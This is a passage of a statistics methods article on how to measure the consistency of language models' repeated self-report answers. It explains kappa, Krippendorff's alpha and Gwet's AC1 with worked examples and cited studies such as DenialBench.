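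Zhu points out that 0.5223 and 0.5231 are so close partly by luck. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the real errors clustered within answers, which raised it again. The simulation is stronger evidence, and its result follows from the reliability formula. Zhu recommends reporting any reliability coefficient with the SD of the correct scores and the value an error-free judge would get. Self-reports have no answer key, so only the first recommendation applies to them, with the SD of the item averages replacing the SD of the correct scores.

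Low reliability caused by restricted range still matters for ranking items or models. It limits how strongly the scores can correlate with anything else. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that it also hampers comparisons between groups, contrary to several earlier papers that had called it harmless there. At a reliability of 0.5, a true difference of 0.8 SDs between two groups of models shrinks to about 0.57 observed SDs (0.8 × √0.5). But the error itself is the more useful measure for a researcher who only wants to know whether a model repeats its answers.

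### When the question changes format

A test-retest correlation covers only the kind of question that both runs used. Contreras wrote 20 rating statements and five scenarios for each of 12 tendencies, such as over-refusal, hedging and flattery, and tested 25 models on them. The models kept their order from run to run, but their order on the rating statements was almost unrelated to their order on the scenarios (mean r = −.067).

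The two results are not quite comparable, because the cross-run correlations come from five scales that Contreras built from the 100 best-behaved statements, while the format comparison uses the original 12 groupings, with only five scenarios in each. Short or mixed groupings lower a correlation, but they would have to measure almost nothing to reduce a strong relationship to zero. Contreras concludes that scenarios and statements engage different response processes.

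Smaller changes to the prompt can matter too. Shao and colleagues repeated their study with a second prompt that kept the response options and the overall meaning. Scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini but changed more for other models, and the moral foundations questionnaire was the most sensitive. They collected the first set of responses in April 2026 and the second in June, so model updates may account for some of the difference.

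### Items that never get a rating

A correlation also requires a rating in both runs, and models sometimes decline to give one. When a model refused or gave an unusable answer, Shao and colleagues asked again, up to five times per item, and kept the first valid rating. Even so, 13.3% of items ended without a valid rating, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the share was 37.8%. Retrying also hides instability in whether a model answers at all. If a model declines an item half the time, five attempts will produce a rating in 97% of runs (1 − 0.5⁵), so the model will appear to answer that item almost every time. The share of first attempts that fail is therefore worth reporting separately.

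### What to report beside r

The mean shift, the average of the second run minus the average of the first, measures the change that r leaves out. It is 1.0 in the example where every rating rose.

The SD of repeated answers to the same item shows the size of the error in scale points. With two runs, it is the SD of the differences divided by √2, which excludes any shift in the mean between runs. Two models can both have a reliability of 0.50 when one has an error of 0.3 points and the other an error of 1 point, if the SDs of their items' true scores are also 0.3 and 1. Hedge and colleagues reported the equivalent figure, the standard error of measurement, beside every ICC. Lin recommends reporting means and SDs for total scores, and the frequency of each answer and the most common answer for single items.

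Verbal labels are a poor guide to stability. Hedge and colleagues cite a convention that calls an ICC of .80 "excellent", while *Elder-Sim* reserves that word for .90 and above. Neither convention accounts for the spread of the items.

A scatter plot shows whether a few points produce the correlation. On a five-point scale, points can fall on only 25 positions, so the plot should show how many items lie on each. Hedge and colleagues measured an ICC of .70 for a task on directing attention, and it fell to .56 when they left out one unusual participant. In set A, removing the only item answered "yes" in both runs lowers r from 0.26 to −0.03, although the runs still agree on 94 of the remaining 99 items.

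## How do kappa and alpha correct agreement for chance?

Most of the 95 matches in set A occur because the model nearly always answers "no". Kappa and alpha remove the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in whether they count all mismatches equally.

### The common form

Call the observed agreement A_o and the agreement expected by chance A_e. Perfect agreement would exceed chance by 1 − A_e, and the runs actually exceed it by A_o − A_e. The coefficient is the share of the possible excess that the runs achieve:

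coefficient = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Either coefficient is 1 when the runs always match, 0 when they match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often.

Without correcting for chance, figures from different questionnaires are hard to compare. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in their survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that two people choosing labels at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. A yes/no item would therefore look more stable than one that also offers "unsure", even if a model answered both at random.

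Researchers cannot observe A_e. Menzner and Leidner (2026) stress in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it follows from an assumption about what the answers would look like if they did not depend on the item.

### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed his kappa in 1960 for two particular raters, such as two psychiatrists who diagnose the same patients. Each rater may have lasting habits, so the formula keeps their marginals separate:

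A_e = Σ_c p_1c × p_2c

p_1c is the share of items to which rater 1 gives answer c, and p_2c is the same share for rater 2. In set A, 4% of the answers in run 1 and 3% of those in run 2 are "yes", so A_e = 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.260.

Joseph Fleiss's version, from 1971, takes any fixed number of raters and treats them as interchangeable. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, derive it step by step. If J runs answer every item, and x_ic of them give answer c to item i, the share of matching pairs for that item is

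P_i = (Σ_c x_ic² − J) / (J(J − 1))

and A_o is the average of P_i over the items. For wording 1 in set B, with 18 "no" and 2 "unsure", P_i = (324 + 4 − 20) / 380 = 0.81, the same as counting 154 matches among 190 pairs. The expected agreement uses pooled marginals:

A_e = Σ_c p_c²

where p_c is the share of answer c among all answers from all runs. Set A has 7 "yes" among 200 answers, so A_e = 0.035² + 0.965² = 0.93245, and kappa is again 0.260.

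### When the raters are runs

Pooled marginals suit runs of one model under one condition, because the runs have no lasting differences in how they answer. If each item gets its own conversation, it is arbitrary which answer is assigned to run 1. Relabeling set A so that all five mismatched items have their "yes" in run 1 gives the runs 6% and 1% "yes" and raises Cohen's kappa from 0.260 to 0.273. Fleiss' kappa stays the same because the pool of answers is unchanged. Pooled marginals also suit runs that each fill in a whole questionnaire, since any of the conversations could equally be labeled the first run.

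Using separate marginals makes a bigger difference when the columns are different wordings. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 20 of 100 items under one wording, and to the same 20 plus 40 others under a second wording. The answers match on 60 items, but Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.17. Cohen's kappa is higher because it uses each wording's own rate of "yes", and with rates this different, fewer matches are expected by chance. A researcher who wants to know whether the wordings are interchangeable needs Fleiss' kappa, which pools the two rates, because the rise in "yes" answers is part of the disagreement.

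Artstein and Poesio prove that, with two raters, the pooled coefficient is never higher than Cohen's. They also note that Fleiss called his coefficient kappa although it extends Scott's pi. A paper that reports "kappa" without naming the version therefore leaves its chance baseline unclear.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement:

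α = 1 − D_o / D_e

If every mismatch counts as 1, then D = 1 − A and this is the common form rearranged. To compute it, an analyst lists every ordered pair of answers within each item. An item with m answers has m(m − 1) such pairs, and each pair gets the weight 1/(m − 1). Let o_ck be the total weight of pairs with answers c and k, n_c the number of answers c that have at least one partner, and n the number of all such answers. Then

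D_o = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_k o_ck δ²_ck

D_e = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_c Σ_k n_c n_k δ²_ck

where δ_ck is the distance between answers c and k. For unordered categories it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not.

In set A, each of the five mismatched items gives one yes–no pair and one no–yes pair, so the observed disagreement is D_o = 10/200 = 0.05. The expected disagreement is D_e = 2 × 7 × 193 / (200 × 199) = 0.0679, so alpha is 0.264. All three coefficients are about 0.26 even though the runs agree on 95% of items, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox.

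The n − 1 corrects for small samples. It corresponds to drawing two answers from the pool without putting the first one back. When no answers are missing, it is the only difference between Fleiss' kappa and alpha with this 0-or-1 distance, and its effect shrinks as the number of answers grows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two raters and complete data. This is wrong, because in the wording example alpha is 0.17, close to Fleiss' kappa, while Cohen's kappa is 0.29.

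Neither kappa nor alpha can describe a single item. If the data are 20 answers to one question, the pool contains only those answers, so observed and expected disagreement are equal and alpha is 0 no matter how steady the model is. Both wordings in set B would get 0, although one produced far more spread. Entropy is a better measure for a single item.

Alpha allows missing answers, which is useful when a model sometimes refuses. An item with two valid answers out of four runs still contributes one pair, while an item with only one valid answer is excluded. The calculation doesn't account for why an answer is missing, so if a model tends to refuse the questions it would otherwise answer inconsistently, alpha will be too high. A researcher can check for this by counting refusal as a separate category.

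### Choosing a distance for ratings

For ratings, the distance can grow with the size of the change. The interval distance is the difference between the two ratings, c − k. The ordinal distance uses only the order of the ratings and how often the data contain each one:

δ_ck = (n_c + … + n_k) − (n_c + n_k)/2

The sum runs over every rating from c to k, so two ratings are far apart if many answers lie between them, and unused ratings add nothing. The formula for alpha squares either distance.

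Three invented models each rate five statements twice:

| Model | Ratings in runs 1 and 2 | Nominal α | Ordinal α | Interval α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1–1, 2–3, 4–4, 5–6, 7–7 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Y | 1–1, 2–6, 3–5, 4–4, 7–7 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Z | 1–1, 6–6, 6–7, 7–6, 7–7 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Models X and Y use the same ten ratings and each change two answers, so nominal alpha is the same for both. Alpha differs under the other two distances because Y's changes are larger.

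Model Z's ratings never change by more than one point, and its interval alpha is as high as X's. But nearly all its ratings are 6 or 7, and it switches between them on half of those items. Ordinal alpha treats these switches as large disagreements because 6 and 7 are at opposite ends of the range Z normally uses. Z's interval alpha is high only because of the one statement it rated 1 both times. Without that statement, all three alphas fall to 0.125. Interval alpha behaves much like the absolute-agreement ICC and has the same weakness when the items hardly differ.

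In Krippendorff's worked example, which has four observers, 12 units and seven missing values, alpha is 0.743 with nominal distance, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval. Because the choice of distance can change alpha this much, researchers should make it before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the most flattering figure.

A distance can also compare sets of answers, such as the traits a model ticks as applying to itself. Menzner and Leidner use the share of options on which two sets differ. They warn that this measure counts an option missing from both sets as agreement, so a long list of irrelevant traits raises the observed agreement.

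### Weighted kappa

Cohen extended his own kappa to ordered scales in 1968. Weighted kappa gives each mismatch a penalty w_ck that grows with its size:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ_c Σ_k w_ck p_ck) / (Σ_c Σ_k w_ck p_1c p_2k)

where p_ck is the share of items rated c in the first run and k in the second. Linear weights use the size of the difference, |c − k|, and quadratic weights use its square. For model X above, kappa is 0.55 without weights, 0.84 with linear weights and 0.96 with quadratic weights. Papers that report a weighted kappa therefore need to give the weights.

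Weighted kappa compares only two raters and calculates chance agreement from each rater's own distribution of ratings. Alpha with interval distance applies the same squared penalty to disagreements, but it pools the ratings and allows more than two raters, so it can be used for many runs of one model.

### The cut-off of 0.8

Researchers often treat a coefficient of 0.8 as good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the rule to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Krippendorff wrote that when the reliability of hand-coded variables is below 0.8, the correlations between them "tend to be insignificant". Computational linguists adopted the figure for kappa, though they had a different purpose, which was to train programs to reproduce the labels.

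Reidsma and Carletta tested the rule by simulating data with known correct labels and corrupting them in two ways. When the errors were random, a program trained on the labels learned the real pattern even at low kappa. When the simulated coders overused one label, the program learned the overuse too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. If the real pattern was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. They conclude that no single threshold works for all data and that researchers should look for patterns in the disagreements.

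The common labels for levels of agreement, from "poor" to "almost perfect", come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. James notes that not everyone accepts the boundaries between them.

These cut-offs do not apply well to runs of a model. Artstein and Poesio argue that when people agree, a researcher can infer that they understand the instructions in the same way. Agreement between runs does not support that inference, because the runs come from the same model. If the model overuses "no", every run overuses it, and the bias never appears as disagreement.

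Lowering the temperature can also be enough to raise a model's kappa above a cut-off. Suppose a model gives one-word answers and, at temperature 1, says "yes" with probability 0.8 to half of the items and 0.2 to the other half. Two runs match 68% of the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.36. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and kappa is 0.78. At temperature zero kappa is 1, although the model has not changed.

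A low coefficient is also less damaging for runs than for people, because random variation between runs averages out, while two people with different interpretations may go on disagreeing however many items they label. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of eight runs at temperature 1 would have a reliability of 8 × 0.36 / (1 + 7 × 0.36) = 0.82. Whether 0.36 is acceptable depends on how many runs the researcher can do and whether the claim is about a single answer or an average.

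### Language models that judge twice

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used alpha to measure agreement between repeated runs of language models acting as judges. Three models each judged the same texts three times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. In one task, they decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbots' conversations or declared a tie.

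| Judge | Summaries (nominal α) | Conversations (ordinal α) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into a smaller Qwen model | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the steadiest judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that alpha hardly changed with more runs. This is expected, because alpha describes agreement between single runs, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise.

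Turning off random sampling made each judge repeat its judgments but did not make it more accurate. On the summaries, accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average single run. This drop is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier describe it as a loss of performance. A majority vote over three runs did 1.2 to 2.5 points better.

These figures concern judgments about texts and are not benchmarks for self-reports. Some summaries contradict their article and others do not, so a good judge should rate them differently, whereas a model may give the same stock answer to every statement about itself.

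### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from 100 items is an estimate, and a different 100 items would have given a different value. A researcher can measure this uncertainty by resampling the items, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100 in the data, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each drawn item together and compute the coefficient.
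3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The answers to an item have to stay together because the coefficient measures how well they match. Shuffling individual answers across items would leave only the agreement expected by chance.

For set A, the 95% interval for alpha runs from about −0.04 to 0.66. Only one item got "yes" in both runs, and it is missing from 37% of the resamples (0.99¹⁰⁰). In nearly all of those, alpha is zero or slightly negative. About one resample in 500 contains no "yes" at all, so its expected disagreement is zero and alpha is undefined. The data fit anything from no agreement beyond chance to a fairly high level of it, which readers can't tell from "α = 0.26" alone.

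Standard software can do most of these calculations. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha as the general-purpose measure and describe a free macro for the statistics programs SPSS and SAS that computes it with confidence limits. *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistics language R, includes the four common distances and lets users define their own.

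## Why can kappa be low when a model nearly always gives the same answer?

The two runs in set A match on 95 of 100 items, yet kappa is only 0.26. In another invented table, both runs answer "no" to 48 items and "yes" to 47, and differ on the other five, so they again match on 95. But "yes" now makes up about half of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.50 instead of 0.93, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

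Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in their 1990 article "High agreement but low kappa". They also described a second paradox: when answers are lopsided, Cohen's kappa is higher if the two raters use the categories at different rates. For example, relabeling set A raised kappa from 0.260 to 0.273.

Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters both find a trait in 118 of 125 people and disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but the pooled kappa is −0.03.

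### What kappa measures in repeated runs

Suppose a model answers "yes" to item i with probability p_i, and P is the average of p_i over all items. Two runs match on item i with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)², which equals 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i). The average of p_i² is P² + Var(p_i), where Var(p_i) is the variance of the probabilities across items. Observed agreement is therefore, on average,

A_o = 1 − 2P(1 − P) + 2Var(p_i)

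Chance agreement from the pooled marginals is P² + (1 − P)², or

A_e = 1 − 2P(1 − P)

Putting both into the formula for kappa leaves

kappa = Var(p_i) / (P(1 − P))

A kappa computed from real answers approaches this value as the number of items grows. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) proposed defining kappa this way, as a property of a population rather than a calculation procedure. With more than two categories, Kraemer divides the sum of the categories' variances by the sum of the terms P_c(1 − P_c).

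If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, P(1 − P) is the total variance of the answers. Kappa is the share of that variance that lies between items, which makes it an intraclass correlation. *Large sample variance of kappa* (Fleiss, Nee and Landis, 1979) showed that kappa and the intraclass correlation are identical except for terms that vanish as the number of items grows. Restricted range therefore lowers kappa, as it does a test-retest correlation.

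A model can be equally noisy on two questionnaires and get very different kappas. Suppose every item has a usual answer, which the model gives with probability q in any run, and s is the share of items whose usual answer is "yes". A formula in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes from the University of York, then gives

kappa = s(1 − s) / (s(1 − s) + q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²)

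The table uses q = 0.975, so two runs match on 95% of items in every row.

| Items whose usual answer is "yes" | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.95 | 0 |

Set A looks much like the row for 1%. A model that leans towards "no" on all but one item would produce data like this.

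### Stock answers and single items

If a model has the same probability of "yes" on every item, Var(p_i) is zero and so is kappa, apart from sampling error. This holds even if that probability is 0.001, so two runs match 99.8% of the time. Kappa is zero because knowing the question does not help predict the answer.

If the model answers "no" every time, observed and chance agreement are both 1, and kappa is zero divided by zero. An automated calculation needs a rule for this case. In simulations, Gwet replaced a chance agreement of 1 with 0.99999, which makes kappa exactly 1. With that rule, a model that answers "no" to all 100 items in both of two runs gets a kappa of 1, but a single "yes" in either run lowers it to −0.005. Reporting kappa as undefined is safer.

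Alpha is 0 for a single item whatever the answers, and Fleiss' kappa is no more useful there. Suppose J runs answer one item, x_c of them give answer c, and S = Σ_c x_c² / J². Fleiss' formulas, as Moons and Vandervieren write them, become

A_o = (J × S − 1) / (J − 1)

A_e = S

The difference A_o − A_e is −(1 − S)/(J − 1), and dividing by 1 − S gives

kappa = −1 / (J − 1)

The formula no longer depends on the answers, so any mixture of answers gives the same result. Both wordings in set B have a kappa of −1/19, or about −0.05.

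If a researcher computes kappa separately for each question and then averages the results, the average therefore depends only on the number of runs. With five runs it is −0.25, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the model contradicts itself.

### Lopsided answers in DenialBench

Answers as lopsided as those in set A are common when the questions concern a model's inner life. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, tested 115 models from more than 25 providers with a benchmark called DenialBench. It contains 4,595 conversations, about 40 per model, and each has three turns:

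1. The model says which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment.
2. The model responds to the prompt it chose.
3. The model describes what its thinking was like during the writing, then rates it on 16 scales, such as cool to warm or automatic to intentional.

A language model labeled the first and third replies as denials, hedges or neither, and people checked a random sample of the labels. A first reply is a denial if the model that wrote it says it has no preferences.

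Models denied in 11.4% of conversations at the first turn and 18.0% at the third. In 77% of conversations, the model did not deny at either turn. In DeTure, 84 of the 115 models denied in no more than 25% of their conversations at each turn. The Llama models almost never denied, while models in the Qwen 3.5 family denied in 82–95% of conversations at both turns. Most models therefore gave lopsided answers, usually towards engaging with the question, but kappa has the same difficulty whichever answer dominates.

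These shares depend on how the labels handle hedging. DeTure's methods separate hedges from denials, but according to the paper's list of limitations, an answer of genuine uncertainty counts the same as a flat denial. If all the labeled hedges counted as denials, the third-turn rate could reach about 24%. The third-turn survey's introduction also cites research on introspection in language models, and this may make models more willing to describe an experience.

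For some models, the rate of denial depended heavily on the question. GPT-5.1 denied in 5% of conversations at the first turn and 85% at the third, and Kimi-K2.5 went from 2.5% to 100%. Between the two turns, denial rates rose above 25% for 17 models and fell below it for seven.

Kappa can differ widely between models with similar agreement, as a calculation that treats the two turns as two yes/no items shows. Two separate conversations with GPT-5.1 would match on 82.5% of the labels, averaged over the turns. For a model that denied 90% of the time at both turns, which is within the range for Qwen 3.5, they would match on 82%. Kappa is 0.65 for GPT-5.1 but 0 for the other model, because only GPT-5.1's denials depend on what it was asked.

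DeTure also found that when a model denied at the first turn, it denied at the third in 52–63% of conversations, compared with 10–16% when it had not. This comparison pools all the models, so the difference may largely reflect some models denying everywhere. Among conversations with no earlier denial, models later denied in 9.8% of those where they had chosen to write about consciousness and 16.2% of the others. However, the models picked their own topics, and DeTure thinks it more likely that a common cause explains both the topic and the denial than that one affects the other.

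### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one answer dominates, and proposes a coefficient, AC1, that estimates it differently. AC1 has the same form as kappa and differs only in the chance-agreement term, A_e.

1. A rater either knows the right category or guesses, and a guess is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Two raters can match by chance only if at least one of them guesses.
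2. Chance agreement is the probability that at least one rater guesses, multiplied by the probability of a match when that happens. A match after a guess has probability 1/2.
3. Nobody can observe how often raters guess. Gwet approximates it by how evenly the answers split, using the variance of the answers, p(1 − p), divided by its largest possible value, 1/4. Here p is the pooled share of "yes", and the result is 4p(1 − p).
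4. Multiplying by 1/2 gives A_e = 2p(1 − p).

In set A, p is 0.035, so A_e is 0.068 and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068) = 0.95. In the balanced table, AC1 is 0.90, the same as kappa. As kappa falls from 0.90 to 0 across the rows of the earlier table, AC1 rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

With K categories, the chance term is

A_e = Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c) / (K − 1)

*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper about the paradox, points out that this cannot exceed 0.5, even when some raters answer entirely at random.

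AC2 is a version for ordered ratings, with partial credit for near matches. The credit w_ck is 1 when ratings c and k are the same and falls to 0 for the widest possible gap. Observed agreement is the average credit, and chance agreement is

A_e = T / (K(K − 1)) × Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c)

where T is the sum of the credits over all K² pairs of ratings. Without partial credit, T equals K and the formula is the same as for AC1.

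Model Z, from the alpha examples, rated one statement 1 and all the others 6 or 7. Its interval alpha was high only because of the statement it rated 1. Its AC2 is 0.97 with or without that statement, on a seven-point scale with credit that falls with the square of the difference between ratings.

AC2 is high here partly because the scale includes ratings the model never used. On a seven-point scale, a switch from 6 to 7 gets a credit of 35/36. If the scale had only those two points, the switch would get no credit, and the four pairs of 6s and 7s would have an AC2 of 0. Researchers who report AC2 should therefore give the length of the scale as well as the weights.

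### The dispute over AC1

AC1 has become popular. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) reports that references to Gwet's 2008 paper rose from three in 2010 to 160 in 2021.

The main argument for AC1 is that if raters are equally accurate on people with and without a trait, how often they agree does not depend on how common the trait is. Gwet thinks a measure of reliability should not fall sharply when only the trait's frequency has changed. In a simulation with a trait present in 95% of people and raters who guessed 5% of the time, kappa was 32–39% too low on average, while AC1 was within 1% of the true value.

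Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, also favour AC1 and criticize kappa. They computed ten coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 observations, and they rank AC1 just behind the G index, which is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. But they judged coefficients partly by whether their values fit a reader's intuition about a table. That is weak evidence about lopsided tables, because people dispute whether intuition is right about those tables.

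Vach and Gerke object that AC1 measures a different quantity. If two raters answer independently and each says "yes" with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). AC1 uses this expected disagreement where kappa uses expected agreement. For a fixed rate of matches, kappa falls and AC1 rises as the answers become more lopsided. In their example, two raters each say "yes" 90% of the time and match on 80% of cases, the lowest rate possible when both say "yes" that often. Their AC1 is 0.76 and their kappa is −0.11.

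They also dispute the simulation. Its true value is the coefficient that would result if all matches involving a guess could be identified and removed. AC1 was built to estimate that quantity, so it unsurprisingly comes closer than kappa does.

For self-reports, the most damaging case is a model that ignores the question. Suppose it says "yes" with probability 0.035 to every item. Two runs will match on about 93% of items, and AC1 will be about 0.93, close to Set A's 0.95, even though the answers are random. Menzner and Leidner also note that AC1 can be positive for raters who answer independently of each other and of the item.

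Other statisticians don't consider the low kappa a paradox. Moons and Vandervieren cite a 2002 article in which Kraemer and colleagues respond to criticism of kappa by saying that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population. On this view, 0.26 is the right value for set A, because the questionnaire hardly distinguishes one item from another.

Kappa describes the model and the chosen items together. Like a correlation, it rises when the set includes items with obvious answers. Adding ten items to set A to which the model always answers "yes", such as whether it can write in English, raises kappa from 0.26 to 0.79. A kappa for self-reports is therefore hard to interpret without the list of items, and comparisons between models require the same list.

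Gwet's AC1 assumes that a rater either recognizes the right category or guesses among the categories with equal probability. This doesn't fit runs of a model well. A model that gives a stock denial with probability 0.965 does neither, yet AC1 would count most of its denials as if the model knew the answer. Researchers need kappa or alpha to tell whether answers depend on the question. If they only want to know whether the model repeats itself, they can use observed agreement, and the AC1 of 0.95 in set A adds nothing to it.

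### What to report together

Observed agreement, the share of each answer and one chance-corrected coefficient are enough to distinguish the main cases. If agreement and kappa are high and the shares are balanced, the model gives different answers to different items and repeats them when asked again. If agreement is high but kappa is low and the shares are lopsided, either the model gives nearly the same answer whatever the item, or the items all call for the same answer. These statistics cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the researcher has to look at the items.

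Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting at least one alternative, to show how much the result depends on the choice. If the alternative is AC1, it should not be described with Landis and Koch's verbal labels, which they wrote for kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applied those labels to AC1, and many others followed. Vach and Gerke advise against this because AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same data, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

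Agreement can also be computed separately for each answer. For "yes", it is twice the number of items answered "yes" in both runs, divided by the total number of "yes" answers across both runs. In set A, agreement is 2/7, or 0.29, for "yes" and 188/193, or 0.97, for "no". In the balanced table, both are 0.95.

A full report on set A could then read: "The runs matched on 95 of 100 items, and 3.5% of answers were 'yes'. Alpha was 0.26 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.66). Agreement was 0.97 for 'no' and 0.29 for 'yes'." These figures show that the model's "no" answers are repeatable, and that a "yes" in one run was usually a "no" in the other.

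## Which chance baseline fits which question?

The analyst chooses what counts as chance, and the choice can change a coefficient greatly. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three people tick types of bias in four news sentences, using a list of 31 types. The same ticks give a coefficient of 0.23 if the analyst estimates chance agreement from how often people ticked each type, and 0.83 if the analyst sets it at one half. Both calculations are correct, so the analyst has to choose based on the research question.

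Each baseline stands for a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that a researcher wants to rule out.

| Research question | Baseline | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model do better than blind picking? | Uniform over the options | Every option is equally likely on every item |
| Does the answer depend on the item? | The model's own marginals, or answers shuffled across items | The model draws every answer from one pool, whatever the item |
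| Does the answer depend on what the options mean? | Content-free items | The model picks by position or label |
| Is it more stable than an ordinary opinion? | Matched questions about something else | Questions about the model are like any other open question |
| Do models agree beyond a shared stock answer? | Other models' answers to the same item | This model answers as models generally do |

### Every option equally likely

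Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed the simplest baseline in 1954. If there are k options and each is equally likely, two answers match with probability 1/k, so

S = (A_o − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For set A, S is (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.90. With two options, S equals the G index, which Silveira and Siqueira ranked above AC1 and kappa.

S is misleading when a model leans towards one answer. The model that ignores the question and says "yes" to each item with probability 0.035, which had an AC1 of 0.93, gets an S of 0.86. Menzner and Leidner simulated raters who ticked each label 20% of the time regardless of the item. These raters scored 0.36 on average with chance fixed at one half, and about zero with chance estimated from pooled marginals.

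At the same level of agreement, S also rises with the number of options, even if the model never uses some of them. Two runs that match on 60% of items have an S of 0.20 with two options, 0.40 with three and 0.50 with five. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* (2012) warns that a uniform baseline may underestimate chance agreement because it counts unused options. Adding unused options doesn't change Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha, because their share of the answers is zero.

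A uniform baseline is more useful when the design of a test determines which answer counts as consistent. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property, with chance set at 1/2 for yes/no judgments. Mistral Large scored −0.44 when it judged its own invalid examples of a concept, meaning its two answers were consistent only 28% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, but a habit of calling any example valid could lower the figure to 28%.

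### The model's own marginals

Fleiss' kappa and alpha use this baseline. If three runs all have to match, the chance term becomes Σ_c p_c³ instead of Σ_c p_c².

*Consistent but Biased* (2026) shows how much this correction can change a comparison. Teams of language models chose one of five rulings on how to treat each of 20 clinical cases, and the researchers varied the personality of the model that chaired the team. All three runs agreed on 85% of cases under an autocratic chair and on 50% under a neutral one. But the autocratic teams gave one ruling so often that the agreement expected by chance was 81%, compared with 25% for the neutral teams. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 for the autocratic teams and 0.31 for the neutral ones, with wide and largely overlapping intervals. The autocratic teams repeated themselves more, but the results don't show that they responded more consistently to the details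 of a case.

This baseline is too strict if every item really calls for "no", because it then counts correct answers as chance.

### Answers shuffled across items

Shuffling tests nearly the same null hypothesis without a formula for chance agreement:

1. Within each run, reassign the answers to the items at random.
2. Compute the statistic on the shuffled table.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as high as the real one.

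Every shuffle of set A keeps four "yes" answers in run 1 and three in run 2. The average agreement across shuffles is 93.24%, the same as the chance term in Cohen's kappa. In 88% of shuffles, no item gets "yes" in both runs, and the runs match on 93 items. In the other 12%, at least one item does, and the runs match on 95 or more. The real runs match on 95 items, which is not clearly different from what we would expect if the answers did not depend on the item.

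Shuffling works with any statistic, including those with no simple formula for chance, such as the average similarity of embeddings. *Consistent but Biased* used 100,000 shuffles to test whether the cases that led to surgery under a neutral chair also did so under other chairs. For an autocratic chair, the rank correlation was 0.65, and fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 gave a correlation that strong. For a chair who avoided decisions, it was 0.27, and about half of the shuffles gave a correlation at least that strong.

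A shuffle can only move answers between items with the same options, so a questionnaire that mixes yes/no items with five-point ratings needs separate shuffles for each type. The null hypothesis is also easy to reject, because a few items with obvious answers are enough to make the real answers agree more than the shuffled ones, just as they raise kappa.

Simulated answers can show how little a good score requires. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, a statistical procedure that used no language model beat every model on some of the psychometric criteria. A high score on those criteria was therefore not evidence that a model had understood the questionnaire.

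### Items with no content

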